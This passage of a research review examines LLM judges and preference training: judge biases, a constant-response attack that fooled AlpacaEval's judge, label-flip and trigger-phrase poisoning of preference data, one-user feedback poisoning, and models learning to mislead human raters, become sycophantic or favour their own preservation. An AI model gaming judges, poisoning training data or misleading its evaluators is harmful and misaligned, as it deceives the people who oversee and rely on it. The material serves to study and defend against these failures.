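Collecting enough human votes for a new model on Arena can take weeks or months. Automatic benchmarks are faster because a judge model replaces the human voters. A program inserts a prompt and two responses into a fixed template that asks which response is better, then extracts the verdict from the judge's output. Popular benchmarks compare every model with one fixed opponent, the baseline, because comparing all possible pairs would require far more judgments. AlpacaEval 2.0, for example, has 805 prompts and uses GPT-4-Turbo as both baseline and judge.

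Developers also use judge models in training. The judge's verdicts can replace annotators' choices in RLHF, or a developer can sample several responses to a prompt and keep the one the judge rates best (best-of-n selection). In either case, one model may make every judgment, and anyone with access to it can study its errors by querying it thousands of times.

### Order of presentation

Researchers test for order bias by showing the judge the same pair of responses twice, swapping their order the second time. If the judge picks the response shown first both times, or the one shown second both times, it is reacting to position. *BayesJudge* (2026) reports this test for three fast, inexpensive models on SummEval, a collection of machine-written news summaries.

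| Judge | Pairs where order affected the verdict | First response both times | Second response both times |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 142 | 38 | 68 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 329 | 27 | 273 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 908 | 1 | 794 |

The size and direction of the bias can both vary. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) reports that GPT-4o-mini favoured the *first* response on 21 of 29 questions. The two studies may disagree because they used different tasks and templates. Yagubyan's result is also harder to interpret because Yagubyan randomised the order between trials, and the paper doesn't make clear whether "A" stands for a position or a particular response.

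Order bias is hard for a provider to exploit on a benchmark because, if the baseline always comes first, every competitor gets the same advantage or handicap. But the bias hides small differences between models. According to the survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), it is strongest when the two responses are close in quality.

Judges also vary from one run to the next. Yagubyan repeated each comparison 50 times with two small OpenAI models. On average, 13.6% of the verdicts on a question went against the majority. A majority vote needed 11 trials to match the 50-trial verdict 95% of the time. The responses were deliberately close in quality, so verdicts would probably be steadier on a benchmark where responses differ more in quality.

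### Length, style and authorship

Length is easier to exploit because the provider controls it. According to the overview in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026), judge models favour longer responses even when shorter ones are clearer or more accurate, and reward models share this bias.

Judges can also prefer a style much more strongly than people do. *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026) compared stories by reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, with stories by other models. Human readers preferred the reasoning model's story 55.2% of the time. The language model judge preferred it in 59 of 60 pairs, and surface style explained part of the difference. A developer who relied on this judge would greatly overestimate how much readers prefer reasoning models' stories.

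Some judges favour their own writing. *UDA* (2025) compared how judges rated their own answers on the Arena-Hard benchmark with how other judges rated the same answers. The difference ranged from −38% to +90%, so some judges rated themselves lower than others did. Disagreement with other judges doesn't prove bias, since a strong model may be right to prefer its own answer. On AlpacaEval, where the judge's own model is the baseline, self-preference would lower every other model's win rate but wouldn't necessarily change their order. Self-preference would matter more if a developer trained a competing model to write like the judge.

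A preference for familiar text can't explain the result about stories. *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) describes earlier evidence that judges favour text with low perplexity, meaning text they can predict easily. But the reasoning models' stories had higher perplexity under Llama 3.1 70B, one of the judges in the study of stories.

Labels saying who wrote a response can also bias judges' verdicts in either direction, according to *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026). *The Silent Judge* (2025) found that verdicts also changed with labels giving a response's source or date. Removing such labels from a benchmark still leaves any recognisable style, which is harder to remove.

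### Comparing against scoring

In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) tested whether style matters less when a judge scores each response separately. They gave four open-weight judges pairs of responses from MT-Bench and recorded which one each judge preferred. Another model then rewrote the losing response to sound more assertive, more elaborate or more flattering, with instructions to leave its facts and mistakes unchanged. The rewriting reversed 35% of pairwise preferences on average, but it reversed the order of the two separate scores in only 9% of cases.

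In a second test, the judges had to assess only whether each response followed formatting instructions, which a program could check. Both responses in each pair followed all the instructions, so the correct verdict was a tie.

| Judge | Comparisons reversed by style | Score orders reversed by style | Correct ties when comparing | Correct ties when scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 32.8% | 9.3% | 2.4% | 84.6% |
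| Llama 3.3 70B | 37.8% | 8.8% | 3.2% | 93.2% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 38.0% | 10.2% | 6.5% | 86.5% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 32.3% | 8.9% | 7.3% | 88.0% |

Order bias and random variation probably explain little of this, because the researchers combined the judge's probabilities from both orders instead of sampling a single verdict. But some of the 35% may not be errors. MT-Bench questions are open-ended, and a reader could reasonably prefer the rewritten version. The formatting test is stronger evidence of a mistake, because style was irrelevant to the stated criterion.

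Comparing responses can magnify the effect of style. Suppose a confident tone adds 0.2 points to a judge's score before the judge rounds it to a whole number from 1 to 7. If the unrounded scores are spread evenly, the tone changes the final score only one time in five, when it pushes the score past a rounding boundary. But if the judge compares two responses that are equally good and differ only in tone, the confident one wins every time.

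When the 0.2 points come from better content, a judge that scores answers separately also misses the difference four times out of five, while one that compares them directly always detects it. The low reversal rate that Tripathi and colleagues found for scores could therefore mean that scoring is less affected by style or that it misses small differences of every kind.

*When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) provides evidence that scoring responses separately misses real differences between them. GPT-5 judged 7,000 pairs of responses to Arena prompts, both by scoring each response from 0 to 100 and by comparing the two directly. When scoring, it used only about 20 different numbers and tied 59.8% of the pairs, compared with 3.9% when comparing directly. Scoring achieved 21% of the possible gain over random choice, and direct comparison achieved 61%.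 When scoring tied a pair but the reference labels favoured one response, direct comparison picked that response 78.5% of the time.

These figures may make comparing look better than it is. The 7,000 pairs include 500 easy ones, and the reference labels are only a proxy for quality, so if the labels and GPT-5 share a preference for style, that preference would count as accuracy. Comparing also lost its advantage in a stricter test, where the judge had to choose among four responses on a limited budget.

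*MENLO* (2025), which covers 47 languages, also found that judges with a detailed grading rubric identified the preferred response up to 18% more accurately when they saw both responses side by side than when they graded each alone. A benchmark could therefore show the judge both responses and still ask it to score each one.

Whether pairwise comparison or scoring works better probably depends on the task. In a third test, Tripathi and colleagues paired a response that followed every formatting instruction with an assertive one that broke some of them. Pairwise comparisons became much less accurate, especially when the assertive response broke only one or two instructions, but the scores still identified the better response despite the difference in style. An open-ended question gives the judge no such instructions to check, so coarse scores can hide real differences in quality.

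Style could also change a ranking. Tripathi and colleagues rewrote the responses of the three lowest-ranked of six models to be more assertive. These models rose considerably in rankings based on pairwise comparisons, while rankings based on scores changed less. All the models in that test are old, and none of the four judges is close to today's strongest, so the 35% and 9% figures may not hold for current judges.

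Scoring also has weaknesses. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) tested six judges on four datasets and found that the order in which a rubric lists its possible scores affects the score a judge gives.

### Cycles and the choice of baseline

A judge's verdicts can also contradict each other. In *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025), Xu, Ruis and colleagues compared trios of models on AlpacaEval's 805 prompts, showing the judge each pair of responses in both orders. GPT-4-Turbo's verdicts were contradictory on 4.0% to 8.5% of prompts, most often when the three models were similarly strong. Verdicts from GPT-3.5-Turbo, a weaker model, were contradictory on 21% to 23%.

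Most of these contradictions involve near-ties, such as when the judge rates A equal to B and B equal to C, but A better than C. Without a category for ties, the rates drop to at most 2.9% for GPT-4-Turbo and 2.0% for GPT-3.5-Turbo. One of the three responses therefore beat both others on at least 97% of prompts, and cycles like the one in the nine-rater example from the section on preference games were rare among these trios.

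When Xu and colleagues averaged the verdicts over all prompts, they found no cycles among 20 models, but the ranking still depended on the baseline. They used each model as the baseline in turn, and only 20% of the models kept the same position in all 20 rankings. On average, two rankings agreed on 61% of positions. In one case, GPT-4-Turbo tied with GPT-4o, which beat Claude 3 Opus 68% of the time. Under the Bradley–Terry model, GPT-4-Turbo should also have beaten Opus 68% of the time, but it won 72%. With 805 prompts, chance could produce a gap that small, so some of the disagreement between the rankings may be noise.

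*Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection* (Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues, 2026), a later study with more comparisons, found a simpler reason why the baseline matters. It tested 22 baselines on the 750 prompts of Arena-Hard-v2.0 and checked each resulting ranking against a round-robin, in which every model is compared with every other. With DeepSeek-V3 as the judge, the best baseline, Gemma 3 27B, ordered only 5 of the 231 pairs of models differently from the round-robin, while the worst, o3, ordered 21 differently. o3 was the strongest model in the set and beat every competitor on about 500 of the prompts, so those prompts gave no information about which competitor was better.

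The baseline also affected agreement with human voters. Rankings put about 79% of pairs of models in the same order as Arena with Qwen3 32B as the baseline, and 66% with o3. Whoever picks the baseline can therefore change a ranking without changing any verdicts. Don-Yehiya and colleagues recommend a mid-ranked baseline. They estimate that a benchmark with o3 as the baseline would need 1,372 prompts to reliably detect that one model beats another 55% to 45%, counting only the prompts that separate the two.

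A round-robin removes the need to choose a baseline but requires many more comparisons. Xu and colleagues reduce the number by matching each new model with opponents of similar strength. In a field of 20, a new model then needs about five opponents instead of 19, and the resulting rankings agreed with Arena's almost as well as the full round-robin's did.

### The constant response

Zheng, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks*, submitted a program to AlpacaEval 2.0 that gave the same uninformative text in response to every prompt. It reached a length-corrected win rate of 86.5%, when the best verified model had 57.5%. The text caused GPT-4-Turbo, the judge, to misinterpret the structure of the template. Texts that only praised themselves or asked to win had win rates below 1%.

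The benchmark's correction for length raised the constant response's win rate above the uncorrected 76.9%, because the response was short. The attack also worked on MT-Bench, which grades responses one at a time, where a version of the text scored 9.55 out of 10.

Newer judges also accepted uninformative responses in the related task of checking answers to questions with known solutions. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) reports that GPT-4o accepted responses containing only punctuation as correct up to 35% of the time. Some open-weight models accepted another nearly empty response 60% to 90% of the time. The researchers trained their own judges to resist such responses, which brought the error rate close to zero, but this doesn't show how those judges handle new attacks. *LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)* (2025) tested a range of attacks and defences, and found judges vulnerable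 both when scoring responses and when comparing them. No defence was best on all three of robustness, ordinary accuracy and cost.

Benchmark operators can also test a judge before using it. *LLM Judges Have Dark Current* (2026) proposes giving the judge two identical responses and checking whether it names a winner. A judge that always declares a tie would pass this test, so the procedure also checks whether the judge can tell better responses from worse ones. In the main experiment, one judge passed the first test but failed the second.

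### How much the defences help

**Swapping the order** of the two responses works best for judges that are only weakly biased by order. Xu and colleagues compared judging each pair in both orders with judging it once in a random order. Using both orders reduced GPT-4-Turbo's contradictory preferences by 17% to 44%. It slightly increased GPT-3.5-Turbo's, because the two verdicts often cancelled out and left a near-tie.

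Swapping the order of each pair can also leave many comparisons undecided. *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores* (2026) tested judges on the relevance of search results and found no consistent winner in 24% to 45% of comparisons. When there was a consistent winner, every judge was right more than 85% of the time. Discarding the undecided comparisons would make the judge look accurate but leave out the closest comparisons.

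Two newer methods use the verdicts from both orders without turning disagreements into ties. *DIAL* (2026) estimates the effect of order as part of the Bradley–Terry model, much as Arena does for votes that favour the response on the left. *TrustJudge* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2025) adds up the judge's probabilities for each verdict across the two orders. With Llama 3.1 70B as the judge, this cut the share of small groups of responses with contradictory verdicts from 15.2% to 4.4%. *TrustJudge* also replaces whole-number scores with probability-weighted averages on a finer scale, which reduced conflicts between scores and comparisons from 23.3% to 14.9%.

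Length control had a larger effect on rankings. In Xu and colleagues' data, it raised AlpacaEval's correlation with Arena (Kendall's τ) from 0.632 to 0.821, so the share of model pairs ranked in the same order by both rose from about 82% to 91%. Replacing the fixed baseline with a round-robin raised this share to 93%. However, the Arena ranking in this test had been corrected for style, so a length-controlled benchmark was bound to match it better than an uncorrected one. A provider can also exploit the correction with a very short response, as the constant response showed.

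Language models used as judges can share a bias, just as human raters can. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) studied judges that decide whether a response to an attack is harmful, and found that averaging several of them didn't remove their systematic errors.

Choosing a better judge may help more. In a separate test, Landesberg had five judges give absolute scores to four responses for each of 500 prompts. Llama 3.3 70B achieved 19% of the possible gain over random choice, Claude Sonnet 4 48% and GPT-5.2 69%.

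Asking a judge to reason before giving its verdict has mixed effects. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) found that judges using a thinking mode were 5 to 12 percentage points more consistent under bias tests on difficult chat prompts. When Xu and colleagues asked GPT-4-Turbo to write out its reasoning while comparing three similarly strong models, the number of prompts on which the order of the responses never changed a preference rose from 217 to 301 out of 805, but the number with contradictory preferences rose from 68 to 153. GPT-4-Turbo is not a modern reasoning model, so this result may not apply to current ones.

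Telling a judge to ignore its biases also helps somewhat. *Assessing Judging Bias in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) reports improvements of up to 19% from a warning in the instructions and up to 27% from examples of unbiased judging, though the examples worked inconsistently on factual questions. In Tripathi and colleagues' formatting test, judges were told to ignore length and order and to be as objective as possible, but they still favoured the more assertive or elaborate of two equally correct responses.

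*Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) found that fine-tuning on preference data made most judges more consistent, although one small model got worse. *The Silent Judge* found that judges' explanations often leave out the cue that changed the verdict, so developers who read them to look for bias could miss it.

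## Training experiments in which comparisons are swayed

A judge model that favours confident answers can raise another model's benchmark ranking without changing that model, but training a model on the same verdicts does change it. Researchers have measured such changes in models they trained. Most of these models are small by current standards, with fewer than ten billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network).

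### Labels flipped at random

Swapping the winner and the loser in a random share ε of the comparisons shrinks every win rate's distance from 50% twice as much as the coin tosses described earlier, multiplying it by 1 − 2ε instead of 1 − ε. In theory, the better response still wins more often until half the labels are wrong, but the gaps between fitted scores shrink. Small gaps halve when 25% of labels are wrong, and large gaps halve at a lower percentage.

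In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) tested this on HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public set of human comparisons, by training two kinds of reward model with up to 50% of the labels flipped. The average score gap halved when 16% of labels were flipped in a network with 86 million parameters, and when 33% were flipped in one with 2 billion, so the theory is only a rough guide to real networks.

Developers usually check a reward model's accuracy, the share of unseen pairs on which it picks the labelled winner. Flipping 10% of the training labels lowered accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points, but the model's picks differed from those of a reward model trained on clean labels for 11% of pairs. Accuracy didn't reflect the size of this change because new correct picks offset most of the new mistakes.

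Wu then used the reward models for best-of-n selection, choosing among up to 64 responses to each of 200 prompts, and scored the choices with the clean reward model. The benefit of selection shrank as the share of wrong labels rose, and disappeared at 50%. The corrupted reward models' own scores still rose with the number of responses, so a developer who looked only at those scores would have seen steady improvement.

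Which labels were wrong also mattered. When Wu flipped the 30% of pairs with the smallest score gaps, the smaller network differed from its clean version on 40% of pairs, compared with 23% when Wu flipped the 30% with the largest gaps. This is surprising, because on leaderboards a single vote moves the scores most when it is an upset. Wu's explanation is that a reward model learns mostly from close pairs. Raters are also least sure of their choice on these pairs.

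Annotators may not notice if someone alters their votes. Wu had 50 people compare responses and then explain their choices. On 200 occasions, the page showed them the response they had rejected instead of the one they had chosen, and they missed the swap 91% of the time. They saw only one response while explaining, and might have noticed the swap more easily with both on the screen.

Large errors have also happened by accident. Wu describes a scoring bug in the UltraFeedback dataset that nobody found until months after the dataset's release. Correcting it changed the preferred response in nearly half of the examples.

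### Labels changed on purpose

Randomly flipping labels on unrelated pairs mostly weakens the training signal, but an attacker can choose flips that all push the model in the same direction. In DPO, the training loss on a pair is −log σ(*z*), where *z* is the winner's score minus the loser's. Swapping the labels changes the loss to −log σ(−*z*), which is larger by exactly *z*. Each flip therefore adds a constant to the loss's gradient with respect to *z*, which pushes *z* down, and the effects of flips on similar pairs add up.

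According to *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026), an attacker may need to add many new comparisons to mislead RLHF, but can steer it towards a target policy by flipping the preferences in a small, well-chosen set of existing comparisons. The paper proposes versions of DPO that resist a limited number of flips, because earlier defences did little to address flips chosen for a particular target. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) notes that false comparisons affect a policy less directly and less predictably than false numerical rewards do.

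The size of the effect varies greatly between models. Fu, Sharma and colleagues (2024), in *PoisonBench*, altered 3% of the pairs in HH-RLHF so that the winning response mentioned a chosen brand or political topic whenever the prompt contained a certain phrase. They trained 22 models on the altered data with DPO. The rate of mentions after that phrase, averaged over two brands and two political topics, rose by less than one percentage point in one model and by 82 in another. Without the phrase, most models behaved almost exactly like versions trained on clean data, so ordinary testing would probably miss the change.

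Larger models weren't reliably safer, as the results for the Qwen2.5 family show:

| Parameters | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B | 7B | 14B | 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Increase in mentions (percentage points) | 8 | 29 | 16 | 31 | 78 | 54 |

In the Llama 2 family the order was reversed, with an increase of 67 points at 7 billion parameters and 12 at 13 billion.

Unlike an ordinary rater, this attacker can rewrite responses as well as change labels. The threat is more relevant to developers who download or buy preference data. Checking the reward model's accuracy doesn't help much here either, since *Best-of-Venom* (2024) found that reward models trained on altered data were about as accurate on clean comparisons as those trained on unaltered data.

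### One user's feedback

Users of a chatbot have less control over the data, because they can only prompt the model and rate its responses. In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) tested whether one such user could change what the model tells everyone else. In their main experiments, they trained Zephyr-7B-beta on 2,000 examples of feedback, 200 from the attacker and the rest from UltraFeedback.

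Afterwards, the model chose a false statement about an invented animal in 51% to 65% of multiple-choice questions, up from 5%. For false financial news, the figure rose from 34% to 81%. The model also wrote code with a particular security flaw in 60% of open-ended tasks. Its score on a short test of general knowledge hardly changed.

The false facts rarely appeared when the model answered freely. Even when 40% of 5,000 examples came from the attacker, the model went back to its original answers. With 5,000 false examples out of 10,000, it gave the false answer 16% of the time. Hillel and colleagues suggest that it's easier to make a model favour something it already does, such as writing insecure code, than to teach it something new.

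These results came from KTO, a training method that uses separate upvotes and downvotes instead of pairwise comparisons. When Hillel and colleagues repeated the test about the invented animal with DPO, which trains on pairs, the false claim appeared in about 11% of multiple-choice answers and 5% of open-ended ones. Those rates are far below the 51% seen with KTO, although the researchers call them comparable. The experiment is much stronger evidence about upvotes and downvotes than about pairwise comparisons.

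Adding honest feedback didn't help much. In the test with financial news, 100 false ratings had a clear effect, and the model still chose the false claim 73% of the time when the false ratings were mixed with 10,000 honest ones. On leaderboards, by contrast, Fleisig and colleagues found that an attacker needs more false votes as the total grows. A likely reason is that all votes on a leaderboard affect the same scores, while honest feedback about cooking or history doesn't correct false claims about the stock market. A developer would need honest ratings on the same question to counteract the false ones.

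The experiment doesn't include the defences of a commercial service. A provider could limit how many ratings it uses from each account or discard feedback on suspicious prompts. 200 ratings from one person on one subject would be fairly easy to spot, but spreading them over many accounts would make them harder to detect.

### When a bias comes with better answers

Comparisons can mislead training even if every rater is honest. In *Alignment Tampering* (Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee, 2026), the model being trained causes the distortion, because it writes the responses that raters compare. The model can tamper without planning to, if its answers are better when they also show some bias.

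To study this, Hahm and colleagues deliberately trained Qwen2.5-7B to write two kinds of response, good ones that contained the word "AI" and poor ones that didn't. They then put it through ordinary preference training:

1. The model wrote four responses to each of 5,120 prompts. GPT-4.1 ranked them by helpfulness and harmlessness, and the best and worst formed a pair.
2. In 41% of pairs, only the winner contained "AI". In 0.12%, only the loser did.
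3. A reward model trained on these pairs learned to value the word itself. Given new pairs with similar content, it preferred the response with "AI" 77% of the time.
4. Training against this reward model raised the share of responses containing the word from 19% to nearly 100%. DPO had the same effect.

When two responses had similar content, GPT-4.1 chose the one without the word "AI" 79% of the time. Human raters who labelled pairs in the same way also produced the pattern in step 2, with 36% in one direction and 1.3% in the other.

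The third step follows because a comparison doesn't record why the winner won. Suppose a reward model scores a response as *a* × quality + *b* × keyword, where quality and keyword are each 0 or 1. If every winner is good and contains the keyword, and every loser is poor and lacks it, the data determine only the sum *a* + *b*. Training that starts with both weights at zero raises them equally. If their sum reaches 2, each weight is 1, and the model gives a response with the keyword a 73% chance of beating an equally good response without it.

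Hahm and colleagues found the same kind of growth with nine other biases, including sexism, promotion of brands such as Nike, and statements favouring the model's own preservation. The growth depended on biased responses being better than unbiased ones. Best-of-16 selection raised the keyword's frequency from 11% to 33% when biased responses were only slightly better, but didn't raise it when they were no better.

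However, distorted comparisons cause only part of this growth. The keyword also became more common even when Hahm and colleagues selected responses with four outside reward models that preferred text without it. Those models were choosing the better responses, which happened to contain the word. In one version of the experiment, 45% of responses contained it. If all of these were better than the rest, choosing the better of two responses would raise the share to 70%. The measured share was 65%.

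To isolate the effect of the comparisons, the researchers used them to train two ordinary models whose good answers had no link to the keyword. The keyword's frequency rose from 10% to 21% in Qwen3-4B and from 11% to 15% in Llama-3.2-3B. It rose to nearly 100% only in a model that could hardly write a good answer without the word. In another test, putting the misleading pattern in 5% of the comparisons was enough to have an effect.

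### Attempts to remove the bias

The strategyproof methods described earlier don't help here, because no rater is lying. Hahm and colleagues tried three kinds of reward model designed to be harder to exploit. WARM averages the parameters of several reward models, InfoRM is meant to discard irrelevant features, and RRM adds training examples that separate relevant features from irrelevant ones.

| Reward model | Highest share of responses with "AI" | Win rate against the starting model |
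|---|---|---|
| WARM | 100% | Above 90% |
| RRM | 67% | 70% |
| InfoRM | 59% | 64% |

The methods that limited the bias also limited the improvement in quality. The same happened over five rounds in which the researchers collected new comparisons from the improved model and retrained. In the fifth round, both the bias and the win rate grew much more slowly. By then nearly all new responses contained "AI", so most new pairs gave the reward model no evidence for or against the word.

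They also tried to detect the problem by checking whether a model's responses to a prompt fell into separate high-reward and low-reward groups. This check flagged 50 of 200 prompts for the biased model and two for an ordinary one, but it had a false-positive rate of 56% when used to identify the affected prompts.

A developer who knew about the bias could add good responses without it and poor responses with it, so that the bias was no longer linked to quality. Finding out which bias to look for is difficult. Hahm and colleagues created this link on purpose, so they say it's an open question whether such a strong one arises in normal training.

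### Convincing people instead of being right

A model can also gain from raters' mistakes. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) reported in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* that ordinary training made models more convincing without making them more accurate. They trained Llama-2-7B to answer questions about long stories and a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model to write programs. People then judged whether the answers and programs were correct, with three minutes per story question and ten per program.

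| Task and source of reward | Change in approval | Wrong answers that people approved |
|---|---|---|
| Stories, reward model trained on Arena votes | +9.4 points | 47% before, 70% after |
| Stories, reward model trained for this task | +6.0 points | 41% before, 65% after |
| Programs, two simple tests | +14.3 points | 30% before, 48% after |

The share of correct answers barely changed. In the stories task, the trained model made up better evidence and argued more consistently for wrong answers. After training, wrong programs were harder to read and often passed the tests the judges wrote. Judges took about as long as before, so carelessness doesn't explain the result. As a control, the researchers rewarded models for being correct. Those models became more accurate and misled people far less often when they were wrong.

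Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, later found that the code for the stories task cut each story to 482 tokens (pieces of words), when the average story had about 5,000. In 86% to 88% of cases, the remaining text didn't contain enough information to answer the question. The reward model received none of the story. Training could therefore make the model's answers more convincing but not more accurate.

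Chandna and colleagues repeated the one experiment of the three that used a general reward model. They used Llama 3.1 and gave both models the full story. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. When they cut the stories again but kept their other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance, though it no longer fell as the reward rose. The missing text therefore explains why the model failed to improve, but the fall in accuracy also depended on something else they had changed.

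About a third of the problem descriptions in the programming task were cut short, a milder version of the same fault. The programming model was not retrained, and the tests were not repeated with human judges.

In a reply published with *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, a version of the critique on the forum LessWrong, Wen and colleagues say truncation is common in training software, and that they withheld the story from the reward model to imitate people who have no time to check a long source. That is a reasonable way to study raters who see too little, but the original paper presented its setup as standard practice. The paper's results are best read as showing what happens when neither the model nor the reward model is given the facts.

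### Winning customers, voters and followers

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained models to win the approval of a simulated audience. Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B wrote sales pitches for products, campaign statements for candidates and social media posts about news stories. For each item, a model wrote two versions, and GPT-4o-mini, playing 20 different people, chose between them. The researchers then trained the model on the version that most of the simulated people preferred. A second method also trained the model to predict the simulated people's comments.

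With the second method, the trained models won between 50.5% and 57.5% of comparisons against their untrained versions. Most kinds of harmful content became more common, even though the models had instructions to stay truthful.

| Model and task (second method) | Win rate | Harmful content | Share before | Share after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, sales | 50.5% | Misrepresentation | 0.9% | 1.3% |
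| Llama, sales | 55.9% | Misrepresentation | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Qwen, elections | 53.0% | Disinformation | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Llama, elections | 54.9% | Disinformation | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Qwen, social media | 57.5% | Disinformation | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Llama, social media | 52.4% | Disinformation | 7.8% | 5.5% |

The abstract makes the link between winning and deception look stronger than the results do. It pairs a 6.3% increase in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but these figures come from different training methods. For elections, it pairs Llama's gain in votes with Qwen's increase in disinformation. Llama's disinformation on social media fell while its win rate rose. With the first method, Qwen's misrepresentation in sales rose by 57% although its win rate hardly changed.

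Many of the percentage increases also start from very small numbers. The test set had 1,024 products, so if a model wrote one pitch for each, that 57% increase means about 15 misleading pitches instead of nine. A control trained on randomly chosen pitches would show how much of the increase comes from fine-tuning alone.

In a test of Llama's sales pitches, human buyers also chose the trained model's version more often, 520 times out of 925 (56%). So the gain in persuasion wasn't limited to simulated customers, but the test doesn't show that false claims caused it.

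### Deviation or equilibrium?

Training on an audience's choices gives a seller an advantage over one who doesn't train. Suppose a trained pitch beats an untrained one 56% of the time. If both sellers train, each wins half the customers, just as when neither trained, but a seller who returned to an untrained pitch would win only 44%. With only these two options, both sellers train in equilibrium, even if customers end up reading more false claims.

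A seller could also train for persuasion and remove the false claims. Removing them would probably lower the win rate only slightly. The automated check found misrepresentations in only 2.6% of Llama's trained sales pitches. If those pitches had won every comparison and all the others had tied, the win rate would have been 51.3%, compared with the measured 55.9%. For Qwen's social media posts, the same calculation gives 52.4%, compared with a measured 57.5%. Most of the advantage must have come from something other than false claims, unless the check missed many of them.

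Each model in *Moloch's Bargain* went through one round of training on its own winning messages. *Moloch's Bargain* shows that the untrained models weren't at an equilibrium, but not that the equilibrium is dishonest. Finding the equilibrium would require training new competitors, including some that avoid false claims, against the winners until none could gain.

The keyword bias in *Alignment Tampering* is not an equilibrium. GPT-4.1 preferred versions of the trained model's answers without "AI" 79% of the time, so a rival that gave those versions would probably win about that often. Training didn't correct the bias because the model rarely wrote a good answer without the word, so good answers with and without it were almost never compared.

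Training can settle on persuasive wrong answers when raters rarely notice the errors, as in the earlier example of the polished response. In the stories task, giving the models access to the facts made training favour correct answers. The outcome can depend on what the rater sees as well as on the pressure to win.

### Which effects come from comparing

Most of these problems would also arise with other kinds of feedback. The reward for Wen and colleagues' programming model used only tests, not comparisons, and people still approved more of its wrong programs. Scores out of ten, like votes, don't record the reason for a preference, so training on them would also reward the word "AI". Training on actual sales could teach the same exaggerations as training on choices between two pitches.

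If raters like responses that agree with them, any reward based on their approval can pass on that bias. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) traces this process from preference data to the reward and then to the model's behaviour. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) cites an April 2025 update to GPT-4o as an extreme case of sycophancy.

Comparisons make it harder to correct a fault that both responses share. In the fifth round of retraining, nearly every response contained "AI", so a rater who disliked the word usually had to choose between two responses that contained it. If responses had been scored separately, the rater could have marked both down. Votes on closely matched pairs also count as much as other votes, which matters if errors on those pairs do as much damage as Wu found.

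Comparisons may be somewhat harder to manipulate than numerical ratings, because a false comparison can only reverse one result, while a false rating can be as extreme as the scale allows. The weaker DPO result in *LLM Hypnosis* is consistent with this, although that experiment compared DPO with upvotes and downvotes, not with numerical ratings.

The source of the feedback also limits how far these results apply to large deployed models:

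| Study | Models trained | Source of the feedback | Test with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wu | Reward models, 86 million and 2 billion parameters | Human comparisons with flipped labels | Whether people noticed swapped choices |
| Fu and colleagues | 22 models, 0.5 to 32 billion | Human comparisons with altered pairs | None for the results given here |
| Hillel and colleagues | Mainly one 7-billion model | Simulated attacker mixed with public data | Checks of the automated judge |
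| Hahm and colleagues | Mainly one 7-billion model | GPT-4.1 | Relabelling of the comparisons |
| Wen and colleagues | Two 7-billion models | Reward models and simple program tests | Judgments of correctness |
| El and Zou | Two 8-billion models | GPT-4o-mini playing 20 people | Choices between sales pitches |

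## What has been observed on leaderboards and in released models

The best-documented problems on the live Arena site and in released models came from providers choosing which versions to test and publish, and from models that users honestly liked. Neither required anyone to cast a false vote. Much of the evidence about Arena comes from interested parties. Arena is defending its ranking, and its main critics include researchers at Cohere, whose models compete on it.

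### Testing many versions in private

*The Leaderboard Illusion*, by Shivalika Singh and colleagues, draws on combined records of about two million Arena comparisons, covering 243 models from 42 providers. Arena's public data leave out private tests, so the researchers also collected 5,800 comparisons from the live site between January and March 2025. They asked each anonymous model who had made it and attributed it to the provider that appeared consistently in its answers. By this count, Meta tested 27 private versions in March, shortly before it released Llama 4, and Google tested ten over the three months. Meta's total rises to 43 when versions on Arena's separate leaderboard for models that read images are included. Models' answers about who made them are sometimes wrong, so some attributions could be wrong too.

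A provider could see the private scores and release only the version it preferred. Singh and colleagues call this an undisclosed policy that favoured a few companies. LMArena replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the rules had been public since March 2024. Those rules, published by LMSYS, did let providers test unreleased models anonymously and withdraw them. But LMArena also promised to "explicitly state" that providers may test several versions, so the old rules were probably unclear about this.

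LMArena also denies favouring anyone. It says that any provider could submit as many versions as the site had room for, and that it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere since January 2025, two to three times as many as for OpenAI or xAI. Singh and colleagues count four unreleased Cohere models on the main leaderboard, all submitted for their study, and none from academic labs. These counts don't show whether smaller providers knew that they could test many versions. The abstract of *The Leaderboard Illusion* on the website of NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, still describes the testing as undisclosed, but it refers to "one provider" where the earlier version names Meta.

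### What choosing the best score adds

Publishing only the best of several scores gives a provider the lottery-ticket effect described earlier. To calculate its size, suppose two versions have the same true strength, and chance gives each measured score a standard deviation of σ. The higher score exceeds their average by half the gap between them. That gap has a standard deviation of σ√2, and the average size of a normally distributed gap is √(2/π) times its standard deviation. The expected gain from picking the higher score is therefore

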